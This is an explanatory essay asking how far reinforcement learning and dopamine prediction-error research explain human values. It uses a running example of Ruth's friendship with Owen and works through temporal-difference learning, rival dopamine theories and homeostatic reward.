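# How far reinforcement learning explains human values and goals

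## What would it mean for values to come from reward?

In reinforcement learning, a learner becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Psychologists first described this in animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms, and neuroscientists later found brain signals that resemble those in the algorithms. Some researchers think this kind of learning is the main source of human values, meaning the things people care about for their own sake, such as a friend or a cause. Others answer that people also adopt goals from one another, set goals for themselves, and act on predictions that have little to do with reward.

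AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, took up the question because humans are the known case of a learning process that produces agents who care about things in the world. Quintin Pope, who helped develop one reward-based theory of values, gave another reason on the podcast AXRP. He said that the best way to reproduce something without fully understanding it is to copy the process that made it, much as a painter copying a painting may capture texture that a photograph misses.

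Suppose Ruth cares about her friend Owen. She likes his company, but she also hopes he gets a job abroad that would take him away from her, and that his children do well long after she has stopped hearing about them. To explain this by reward, we would have to show that something about Owen triggered reward in Ruth's brain, and that she had circuitry that made it rewarding. We would also have to show that the reward strengthened thoughts about Owen rather than thoughts about the café where they used to meet, and that what it strengthened extends beyond their pleasant evenings to a future from which she will get nothing. Finally, we would have to show that she would care about him less now, or not at all, if she had not found those evenings rewarding. This last point is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun a friendship without the reward.

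### How learning from reward works

In the textbook picture, a learner finds herself in a situation, picks an action, lands in a new situation and receives some amount of reward. Her *policy* is how likely she is to take each action in each situation. To choose well, she needs to consider later rewards too, because many useful actions bring none immediately. Waiting for a bus in the rain is not rewarding, but it is how Ruth gets to Owen's. So the learner forms *value estimates*, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the formal version, in which the learner estimates a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in situation *s*. This number is the sum of the future rewards she can expect, and she picks actions for which it is high.

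Ruth can arrive at such a number in two ways. In *model-free* choice, she stores a number for each action and adjusts it up or down with experience. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* traces this to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which an action that leads to reward becomes more likely in future. Model-free choice takes little computation, because Ruth only has to look up the number, but it is rigid. If Owen moves across town, her number for walking to his old street stays high until enough fruitless walks have lowered it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes habits as tendencies of this sort, which are fast, formed by repetition, and slow to adjust when the world changes.

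In *model-based* choice, Ruth works out the answer from a *world model*, her learned picture of how things are and what leads to what. She knows that Owen has moved, so she takes a different bus the same evening. Say she values an evening with him at 10, a wasted trip at 0 and a film at 3. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that he is at home, the visit is worth 4 to her, so she prefers it to the film. This takes effort, and the quality of the answer depends on how accurate her world model is.

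The difference between habit and planning matters a good deal for a theory of values. Acting out of habit requires no idea of an outcome; Ruth may walk to the old street while thinking about something else. To plan, she has to represent outcomes and rate them. She might rate them by the reward she expects for herself, or by how things will go for Owen.

*Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. Suppose Ruth puts on a green scarf, takes the long way round and tells a self-deprecating story, and Owen's laugh triggers a reward in her. If the credit goes to the scarf, she becomes superstitious about it. If it goes to the story, she becomes a little more inclined to joke with anyone. If it goes to the thought that Owen has had a bad week and the story might cheer him up, she begins to develop something like concern for him. The same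 reward could lead to any of these outcomes, so knowing what a person found rewarding isn't enough to predict what they will come to value.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses nearly the same case to illustrate shard theory. In this theory, values are influences on a person's decisions. Past rewards build these influences, and similar situations activate them. When a friend smiles and reward follows, the thoughts that led to the reward gain weight, and the person later feels drawn to spend time with the friend whenever he is near. This explains why Ruth wants Owen's company, but not yet why she hopes he gets the job abroad.

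### Reward, pleasure, goals and values

Much of the dispute comes from using "reward" to mean different things. Here, *reward* means the internal signal that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions preceded it. Owen's laugh is a rewarding outcome, an event in the world that triggers the signal. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a usage in which the "reward" is the event outside the agent and the "reward signal" is the stimulus inside it. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls goes further in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), treating each reward that the genes specify as itself a goal for action. On that usage, anyone who reaches for food because she wants it is pursuing reward, so "people pursue reward" is true almost by definition. If reward means the internal signal, the same sentence is a strong psychological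 claim and may well be false.

*Pleasure* is how a rewarding outcome feels. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger central to the brain's reward system, produced this feeling. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he believed so too, until his group's experiments on food reward in rats led him to separate "wanting" from "liking". *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reviews the evidence. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, and lowering or blocking dopamine has the opposite effect, yet neither change reliably shifts the animals' pleasure reactions. An animal can therefore want something more without enjoying it more. These results are reason enough not to treat "reward" and "pleasure" as the same thing, but they concern eagerness more than learning,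 so they don't settle whether the signal that teaches is also separate from pleasure.

"Value" causes the most trouble, because in reinforcement learning it ordinarily means a value estimate. When Ruth is going to Owen's by bus, the bus stop has a high value estimate, but she doesn't care about the stop itself. If the bus company closed it and opened another, the estimate would fall to zero and she would lose nothing that mattered to her, whereas no other route could make up for losing Owen.

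A *goal* is an outcome that a person represents and tries to bring about. Catching the bus and Owen's happiness can both be goals, but catching the bus is a means and Owen's happiness is an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call these instrumental and terminal goals. They point out that reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome, often mix the two, because people's beliefs about how to get what they want distort the record of what they want. A value, in the sense of something a person cares about for its own sake, is an end. It need not be a goal at every moment, since Ruth cares about Owen even while she is asleep.

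Pope uses "value" more broadly. On AXRP he counted the plans that come to a person's mind. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of a fire crew bringing her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. He also counted the preferences people show when they compare plans. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that many ideas come to mind only because they are easy or familiar, and that it seems odd to call those values. Pope answered that people endorse some of their tendencies more than others, partly because of feedback from those around them. Someone may want to remain a good person but not care whether she remains better at one programming language than another. This answer gives a way to distinguish Ruth's friendship from a mere habit of thought. It also makes other people's judgments part of what a value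 is, so a theory that bases values on reward has to explain those judgments too.

### Evolution and learning within a life

Over many generations, evolution built the circuitry that makes a meal rewarding to a hungry person. Ruth became attached to her friend Owen through learning, within her lifetime. Evolution may explain why humans have brains that form friendships, but it cannot explain why Ruth cares about Owen and is indifferent to the man who sat next to him at school. People often confuse these two processes when they say that humans care about their friends "because of evolution".

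Her friendship also doesn't become a means to an end just because friendship benefited her ancestors. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, call survival and replication the terminal goal of a living thing, and functions such as keeping a steady temperature instrumental goals beneath it. This classifies an organism's functions but doesn't settle what the organism cares about. A person can love a friend without ever thinking about descendants.

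*Innate* or *primary* rewards come from circuitry that evolution built. Secondary rewards, such as money, get their power from experience. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), secondary rewards depend heavily on a person's surroundings, but primary rewards still constrain them strongly. It calls research on how brains code intrinsic rewards surprisingly sparse, with songbirds a notable exception. Studies of people mostly use gambling games and similar tasks that isolate one mechanism at a time. The paper proposes watching people and animals make decisions in more natural settings and inferring the rewards that would explain their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. When someone says that Ruth's friendship grew out of innate rewards, they are assuming a set of rewards that nobody has yet listed.

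One family of theories ties innate reward to the body's needs. Food, for example, is rewarding because it brings an energy supply back toward a set point. Hamidi and Deacon think this is better grounded than simply assuming a reward function, but observe that it still leaves the set points to be explained, and these come from evolution.

Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that evolutionary processes stop at birth. Under a hypothesis called Darwinian neurodynamics, patterns of neural activity copy themselves with variations within a single brain and compete, and the successful ones spread. In a computer simulation by Czégel and colleagues (2021), networks passed activity patterns to their neighbors according to how well each pattern solved a problem. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that such patterns could represent reward functions as well as solutions. If so, a person could acquire new sources of reward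 during her life through a process other than inheritance or ordinary reinforcement. However, Hamidi and Deacon call their reframing largely conceptual, and a simulation that solves puzzles is not yet evidence that Ruth's brain does this.

### Four claims under one name

"Values come from reward" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

The *causal* claim is that past rewards shaped what a person values. Suppose this is true of Ruth: Owen's laughter and evident pleasure at seeing her triggered reward, credit assignment strengthened her thoughts about what would be good for him, and with different rewards she would have come to care about someone else.

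The *motivational* claim, that people aim at reward, does not follow from the causal one. If someone offered Ruth a drug that would trigger the reward signal for the rest of her life, on condition that she never help Owen again, she might well refuse. If she were aiming at reward, refusing would be a mistake by her own standards. If reward merely strengthened her concern for Owen, we would expect her to refuse, because she now chooses out of that concern. A defender of the motivational claim can reply that Ruth is still following her estimates of reward, because she has come to expect so little from the mere thought of abandoning Owen. This reply is coherent, but unless the defender can say which choice would have counted against the claim, he is fitting a reward to whatever Ruth does rather than describing what she aims at.

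That fitting exercise belongs to the *formal* claim, that any goal can be described as maximizing some reward. Researchers call a version of this claim the reward hypothesis. It describes goals without explaining what caused them. Suppose a surgeon had wired Ruth's concern for Owen into her brain last week, without using any reward. We could still write down a function that gives a high number whenever Owen is well, and describe her as maximizing it. The formal claim can also fail where the causal one holds. Describing Ruth as maximizing a reward requires, among other conditions, that she can compare any two outcomes. But she may find no answer to whether keeping Owen's secret is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as being honest with his wife. Rewards could have produced both her loyalty and her honesty without giving her a way to weigh one against the other.

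The claim of *sufficiency* is that innate rewards plus learning explain all human values. It is the most ambitious of the four claims, and Ruth's case shows how it could be false even if reward played a real part. Laughter may have started the friendship, but a promise at a hospital bedside, or the example of a mother who never dropped a friend, may have made it what it is now. A defender could reply that promises and examples matter only because earlier rewards made Ruth responsive to them. That may be right, but the defender would also have to explain those earlier rewards.

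How strong the sufficiency claim is depends on what counts as learning. If learning means only the strengthening of whatever led to reward, the claim is strong and evidence could overturn it. If it also includes imitation, instruction and everything a person picks up by predicting what will happen next, few would deny the claim, but it no longer gives reward any special place. Pope is closer to the broader reading. On AXRP he described most human cognition as the product of learning to predict incoming sensations, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning on top that directs it. On this view, Ruth's understanding of who Owen is and what it would mean for his life to go well comes mostly from prediction, and reward has the narrower role of making her care how it goes.

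## What does dopamine show about learning from reward?

The best evidence that brains learn from reward comes from dopamine neurons, a fairly small group of cells in the midbrain whose fibers reach much of the brain. In the 1990s researchers noticed that many of these cells seem to track a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a learner receives or now expects and the reward she expected before.

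The idea that learning depends on such errors is older than the recordings. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to predict an outcome from one cue, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned little or nothing about the added cue, although the outcome followed it every time, because the first cue already predicted that outcome. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit it with ruling out the older view that animals link two events simply because they occur close together.

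Blocking also helps explain how Ruth avoids crediting her green scarf for Owen's laugh. If she already knows that a self-deprecating story will make him laugh, the laugh doesn't surprise her, so the scarf she happens to be wearing gets no credit. Blocking doesn't help the first time, when the laugh does surprise her and both the story and the scarf could get credit.

### The temporal-difference error

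In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed an algorithm called temporal-difference learning, which applies this principle from moment to moment. It rests on a consistency check. If a learner's value estimates are right, her estimate for the present moment should equal the reward that arrives now plus her estimate for the moment after. Any gap between the two is an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

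Here *r* is the reward in this step, and *V*(now) and *V*(next) are the value estimates for the present situation and the next one. The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full size. After each step the learner shifts *V*(now) by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate.

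In a simple example, a thirsty monkey sees a light and gets a drop of juice a moment later. The juice gives a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 1, so a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. The light always comes on without warning, so the value estimate just before it stays at 0. On the fourth trial, the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice.

| Trial | Light's value estimate | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Estimate afterwards |
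|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

On the first trial, the whole error occurs when the juice arrives. By the third, most of it occurs when the light comes on, because the light is unexpected and predicts the juice, which is then mostly expected. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875, and the estimate drops by half that amount.

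The learner can judge each estimate by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the episode to end. This also lets value estimates spread backward. If a tone regularly comes before the light, the jump in the estimate at the light will raise the tone's estimate, even though juice never directly follows the tone.

### Monkeys, light and juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this equation with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice would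 have arrived, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room marked that moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

These responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. The neurons responded similarly to apple and juice, but not in the same way to a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth. They therefore seemed to track how much better things had gone than expected, without distinguishing one reward from another. They also fired in response to new sights and sounds that made the monkey turn and look, though usually only the first few times.

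To reproduce the timing, Schultz and his colleagues had to assume that the brain represents each delay after a light separately and learns a prediction for each one. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. Critics have since revisited the assumption.

The main finding has held up well. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, researchers have found similar signals in different tasks and species and with different ways of measuring dopamine. The signals are clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives much of the dopamine.

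Direct evidence from people is harder to get, because measuring dopamine from moment to moment in the brain requires surgery. Dudhabhate and Costa include two human studies among the replications they cite. Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) linked people's reward seeking to prediction errors that depend on dopamine. Kishida and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the human striatum at intervals of less than a second. They found that its level combined an error about the reward a person had received with an error about the reward another choice would have brought. The equation above has no term for rewards from choices a person didn't make. If people's dopamine does depend on those rewards, Ruth could learn from an evening with Owen partly by comparing it with the party she skipped.

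### Triggering the error artificially

Dopamine neurons might fire in this pattern without causing any learning. To test whether the signal causes learning, researchers have to produce it themselves. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* traces such work to 1954, when researchers found several brain regions where electrical stimulation reinforced behavior. In later experiments, described by Schultz and colleagues, rats pressed bars to stimulate sites along the dopamine pathways and often chose this over food and sex. But electrodes also excite other neurons, and drugs that block dopamine act for much longer than the brief bursts in the monkeys.

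Optogenetics largely solved both problems. Experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and can then switch those neurons on through an optical fiber for a second or less. Mice will press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that some keep pressing even when each stimulation comes with a shock to the foot. This is good evidence that dopamine reinforces behavior, but it doesn't yet show that dopamine acts as a prediction error, because any pleasant event might also reinforce behavior.

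*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) used blocking to test that. Over 14 or 15 sessions, rats learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound before the same sugar water arrived. Normally, the sound would block learning about the light. In one group, the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar water arrived, creating a prediction error where there should have been none.

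The next day they presented the light alone. On the first trial, the stimulated rats spent more time at the port than rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser, and more than rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. So the timing of the dopamine mattered, not just the amount. But the effect was brief, and averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

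When sugar water stops coming, rats gradually stop going to the port, and the usual explanation is that the dip in dopamine causes them to learn this. In a second test, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons at the moment when the missing sugar water was due. These rats kept visiting the port more than the comparison groups did, and they still did so a day later without stimulation. Their visits did fall below the original level, so either the stimulation did not fully cancel the dip or other circuits also contributed to the decline.

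The same group checked whether dopamine had simply made the sugar more desirable. They paired stimulation with one of two flavored sugar solutions, grape or tropical punch, and later let the rats choose between them. The rats showed no preference for the flavor paired with stimulation. This result bears on whether the teaching signal is separate from pleasure, which the work on wanting and liking left open, because dopamine changed what rats learned about a light without making a drink more attractive. But a preference test measures enjoyment only indirectly, and the rats in these experiments would also work for the stimulation alone.

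Monkeys can acquire a preference through similar stimulation. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw one picture before receiving juice alone and another before receiving juice plus optogenetic stimulation of dopamine neurons. Their dopamine neurons began to respond more strongly to the second picture, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys came to choose it.

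### A circuit that subtracts

If dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error, something in the brain has to compare the current value estimate with the one from the moment before. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that makes this comparison. They first replaced the natural reward, water, with stimulation of the dopamine fibers in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Five mice smelled an odor that was followed by this stimulation on 75% of trials. Over training, the mice developed the familiar pattern, in which dopamine rose at the odor, rose less at an expected stimulation, and dipped when an expected stimulation did not come.

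Meanwhile, striatal cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor responded more and more to the odor, but did not respond directly to the dopamine. A value estimate should behave this way, since it predicts a reward rather than reacting to it. Neighboring cells with D2 receptors showed no such change.

The researchers then stimulated D1 cells in untrained mice, using steady pulses of different strengths and ramps that rose or fell. Dopamine jumped when a steady stimulation began and dipped when it ended. When the stimulation started strongly and faded, dopamine jumped and then stayed low. Dopamine therefore followed the change in the D1 cells' activity, much as the equation requires. The initial burst surprised the researchers because D1 cells inhibit the cells they connect to. The circuit appears to add the most recent input and subtract the input just before it. Since the mice had not learned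 anything in the experiment, the subtraction seems to be built into the brain, while experience supplies the estimates it uses.

Campbell and colleagues also estimated γ from the balance between adding and subtracting. They got 0.53 per second, which means a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Earlier studies of mice estimated it at 0.56 and about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away would count for less than 0.2% of its full size. Ruth plans visits weeks ahead, so either human circuits discount much less steeply, or people rely mostly on planning with a world model over longer periods.

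The cue responses and dips in the odor experiment were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. The group suggests that this is because its stimulation was small and confined to one side of the brain, or because a natural reward involves something else as well. A further experiment with real water is somewhat reassuring. When the group silenced that part of the accumbens, dopamine neurons responded much more to water that the mice expected, as if the prediction were missing.

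Outside researchers found the work impressive but wanted more evidence. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Kauê Costa points out that the mice showed their learning only through facial movements, and says that a change in their choices would make a stronger case. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine.

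### Looking back for causes

In a rival theory, animals learn by looking back from an important event to what came before it. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed the theory in 2022 and named it ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter from their laboratory, gives the example of eating at a new restaurant and soon feeling sick. You search your memory for a likely cause, settle on the restaurant, and avoid it from then on. In ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough to look back from, and the animal learns how often a given cue came before it.

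The two directions can give different answers. Suppose an odor comes 100 times and a drop of water follows it 75 times, but another 75 drops arrive without the odor. Looking forward from the odor, the chance of water is 75%, but looking back from the water, the chance that the odor came first is 50%.

ANCCR predicted dopamine better than the classic model in all 11 tests that Jeong and colleagues ran in mice, according to *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a Transmitter survey of the dispute. In one test, the mice repeatedly received unexpected sugar. Their dopamine response grew with repetition, as ANCCR predicts, whereas the classic model predicts that it will shrink.

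*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of mice that had first learned that odor A meant a 75% chance of water. One group then began to get extra water without any odor before it. The other got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odor, C. In both groups, odor A now came before half of all the water. If mice learned only by looking back from water to how often odor A had come before it, their association between odor A and water should have weakened equally in both groups.

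Mice that got extra water without warning licked less in anticipation when they smelled odor A, and their dopamine response to the odor fell. When odor C came before the extra water, anticipatory licking to odor A held steady, and the dopamine response to odor A still fell, but by less. The dopamine recordings came from 13 mice across the two conditions.

One explanation, from the temporal-difference equation, is that the response to odor A depends on how much the value estimate rises when the odor arrives. Suppose the estimate after the odor is 0.75. If the estimate during the wait before the odor is zero, the rise is 0.75. If the mouse has learned from free water to expect 0.4 during the wait, the rise is only 0.35. When odor C signals the extra water, the mouse has less reason to expect water during an odorless wait, so odor A still causes a large rise.

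But this works only if the model includes a suitable representation of the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a version that ignores the wait predicts no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicts a drop in both. Namboodiri objects to this flexibility. The theory doesn't specify which situations the brain distinguishes, so researchers can keep adjusting them until the model fits, and he worries that it "could literally fit everything". The complaint resembles the one about fitting a reward to whatever Ruth does, except that here researchers can adjust her representation of the world. Qian and colleagues have a partial answer. When they trained artificial neural networks with temporal-difference learning, the networks developed a representation of the task much like the best one the researchers had built by hand.

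A stronger reply comes from an experiment that does not depend on the choice of situations. In 2020 a group put mice in virtual reality and teleported them closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine briefly rose with the forward jumps and fell with the backward ones. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter from the same group, argues that ANCCR does not reproduce this pattern and needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips more when a reward that had a 90% chance is omitted than when one that had a 10% chance is omitted.

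This evidence favors the temporal-difference account for brief dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens. But Namboodiri is right that nobody has produced a single version of it that covers all the results, and he told Mesa that the new circuit findings do not rule out ANCCR. On the question of human values, the two theories are closer than the dispute suggests, because in both of them dopamine helps an animal learn what leads to things that already matter to it.

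### Ramps, movement and threat

In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The Transmitter's essay for ANCCR explains why this ramp is hard to reconcile with the original theory. A large error late in the approach should cause learning that raises the value estimates just before it. The error should then shrink on later runs until the ramp disappears, but the ramp persists in well-trained animals.

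Samuel Gershman replies that value estimates may rise more and more steeply as the goal gets closer. If the estimates on the way to a reward are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, then with no discount the errors between them are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, which form a ramp. But ordinary learning would flatten this curve, because each error raises the estimate before it. Some other process therefore has to keep the curve steep, and critics think that adding one makes the theory much less simple.

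A burst of dopamine at a cue for juice might have more to do with moving than with learning, because an animal that expects juice leans toward it, licks and reaches. The Transmitter's survey reports that dopamine in the striatum also changes when mice move spontaneously, and even when they sit still. Nicolas Tritsch, who led the work on resting mice, says these background changes are so large that it would be hard for cells to learn about reward from dopamine alone.

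Movement probably doesn't account for all of the dopamine findings. In Campbell and colleagues' odor experiment, dopamine changed with training even in mice that did not detectably change their movement when they smelled the odor. In Steinberg and colleagues' work, stimulation on one day altered what rats did the next day, when the laser was off, which would not happen if the dopamine signal only drove movement.

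It is clearer that dopamine neurons do more than one job. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, told The Transmitter that he had been sure the classic model would fit recordings from mice in a virtual maze, but it didn't. Some neurons responded to things the mice saw, others to movement or to the demands of the task. Daw and his colleagues now suggest that each neuron receives only part of the brain's information and calculates an error from that part, so a complete error appears only across the whole population. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist who favors a different model, says theirs matches the recordings only roughly.

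Dudman and Luke Coddington think dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. They point out that trained animals still show a sizable dopamine response to rewards they expect, whereas in the table above the error when the juice arrives falls toward zero. Other researchers have found dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum that respond to threats and not to rewards, and in singing birds dopamine tracks errors in the song.

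The tail of the striatum also receives dopamine signals called *action prediction errors*. They depend on how unexpected an action was, given what the animal usually does in that situation, and need not depend on whether the action led to anything good. Such a signal could build up a routine through repetition alone. If so, evidence that dopamine strengthened a behavior would not show that reward strengthened it.

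### Learning what leads to what

Animals can learn without any reward. In the first half of the twentieth century, Edward Tolman and others showed that rats learn the layout of a maze by wandering through it, and use that knowledge only when they have a reason to. This learning improves the animal's model of the world, and for a long time dopamine seemed to play little part in it.

Dudhabhate and Costa list several findings that fit poorly with the idea that dopamine signals only errors in predicted value. Dopamine neurons can respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of similar size. Dopamine also contributes to learning about events that involve no reward. And when experimenters make a particular reward less desirable, the dopamine response to it falls immediately, before the animal can learn a lower estimate by trial and error. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction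 errors* (2025) reviews how dopamine prediction errors contribute to learning "beyond value".

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* most directly challenges the idea that dopamine is a plain error about value. It reports three experiments in which experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in rats while the animals learned that one event followed another, sometimes with a reward and sometimes without. The rats learned to associate the cues before the stimulation with whatever came next, whether or not it was rewarding. The cues did not become more valuable, even though they should have if dopamine were only an error about value.

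Steinberg's rats may therefore have gone to the port either because they had stored a high value estimate for the light or because they had learned that it meant sugar and they wanted sugar. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the rats sugar until they were sick of it and then turning on the light. If the rats were acting on the stored estimate, they should still go to the port, at least for a while, but if they had been going because they wanted sugar, they should stay where they were.

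This difference matters to how Ruth came to care about Owen. If dopamine raises value estimates, an unexpected laugh from Owen makes the story she just told more attractive to her. If dopamine helps her learn what leads to what, she learns from the laugh that this story makes Owen laugh. Whether she tells it again then depends on whether she wants him to laugh, and the learning signal does not explain why she would want that.

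Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new theory that either greatly improves temporal-difference learning or abandons it. In one candidate theory, dopamine signals errors in predicting many features of the world, not only value. This would keep the central idea that surprise drives learning but give reward a smaller role.

### Habit and working memory

The cognitive scientist Anne Collins has proposed that people can do much of their trial-and-error learning without value estimates. In her account, working memory and habit together produce what looks like learning from reward. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and habit makes people more likely to repeat past choices.

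Suppose Owen has moved into a building with three unlabeled buzzers. Ruth presses the left one and a stranger answers, then presses the middle one and Owen answers. On her next visit she remembers this and presses the middle one, and after ten visits she does so without thinking. She has formed this habit by remembering which buzzer worked and repeating the choice, and she may have no stored estimate of reward. But an observer who plotted her choices would see a smooth curve like the climb from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, and could easily conclude that each successful press had raised such an estimate.

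The two accounts lead to different predictions when memory fails. If Ruth had to learn the buzzers of twenty friends in a week, she would forget some of them and press some wrong buttons more than once. With a value estimate, each failure should make the wrong button less attractive, whereas with a pure habit, each press should make her more likely to press it again, whatever happened. A rising curve of correct answers fits both accounts, so the useful evidence is how people respond to their own repeated mistakes, especially when they have too much to remember.

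If Collins is right, researchers who fit value estimates to people's choices in simple learning tasks may be measuring a mixture of memory and repetition. Action prediction errors would be one plausible way for the brain to build the habits. Reward would still matter, but as information about how to reach a goal the person already has. Ruth uses her memory of the middle buzzer because she wants to see Owen. This account explains less about where that goal came from.

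### Where the reward comes from

All of these theories start with something that already matters to the animal, written as *r* in the temporal-difference equation. Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to calculate the error, beginning with access to a measure of reward. They did not try to explain how the brain arrives at that measure, noting only that the same thing can be worth more or less to an animal depending on its internal state and past experience. Nearly thirty years later, Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

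This hardly matters in the laboratory, because experimenters can make sure that the animal values the reward. They limit a mouse's water and then offer it water, or keep a rat slightly hungry and offer it sugar. Campbell and colleagues used no natural reward, and their mice still learned to anticipate a burst of dopamine that came without anything to drink. The learning mechanism works with whatever signal reaches it, so we cannot learn from studying it which signals human brains produce when someone keeps a promise or helps a stranger.

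To explain Ruth's honesty this way, we could set *r* to 1 each time she tells Owen an awkward truth, and the value estimate for being honest with him would rise to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. But we would be assuming that she finds honesty rewarding, which is what we wanted to explain. We would also have explained only a value estimate. The monkey's estimate for the light fell by half after a single trial without juice. If Ruth's honesty were an estimate of that kind, a few conversations that went badly would be enough to wear it away. That might happen in some people, but we would expect honesty to survive those conversations in someone who cares about it for its own sake.

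The evidence makes the causal claim about values more plausible. Animals, and very probably people, have machinery that can strengthen what came before an unexpectedly good outcome and can extend this effect to earlier and earlier signs of that outcome. But most of the evidence concerns animals working for food or water, over seconds or minutes. To extend these findings to Ruth's friendship, a reward-based theory needs to specify which outcomes the human brain treats as good before it has learned anything about them.

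## What do people find rewarding without having learned to?

Whether food is rewarding depends on the state of the person eating it, so even food, which seems the safest example of an unlearned reward, is not rewarding in itself. Psychologists call this *alliesthesia*, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives several examples. Water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal and warmth to a cold one, and even sea water tastes good to an animal that is short of sodium. So the organism has to compute the reward from both what it gets and what it currently needs.

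### Reward as a return to balance

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed a formula for this computation to join two older theories. Theories of homeostasis, the regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar, explained how the body detects a departure from a *set point* and triggers a correction. But they didn't explain how an animal that needs to eat develops a strategy for finding food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning explained how the animal could learn that strategy, but took the reward as given.

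In their theory, reward is the fall in distance from the set point. For a single bodily level *h* with set point *h*\*, the simplest version is:

*D*(*h*) = |*h*\* − *h*|

reward = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*)

*D* is the *drive*, or distance from the set point, and *k* is the amount the food adds. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3. At level 6, the meal takes the animal to 9, so the distance falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. At level 9, the same meal takes it to 12, so the distance rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1.

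This version is a little too simple. The meal is also worth 3 at level 2, but a starving animal should find it more rewarding than a slightly hungry one does. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make the drive grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 64 − 25 = 39 at level 2 and 16 − 1 = 15 at level 6. The full formula covers many bodily levels at once, and with suitable settings it also makes food less rewarding to a very thirsty animal.

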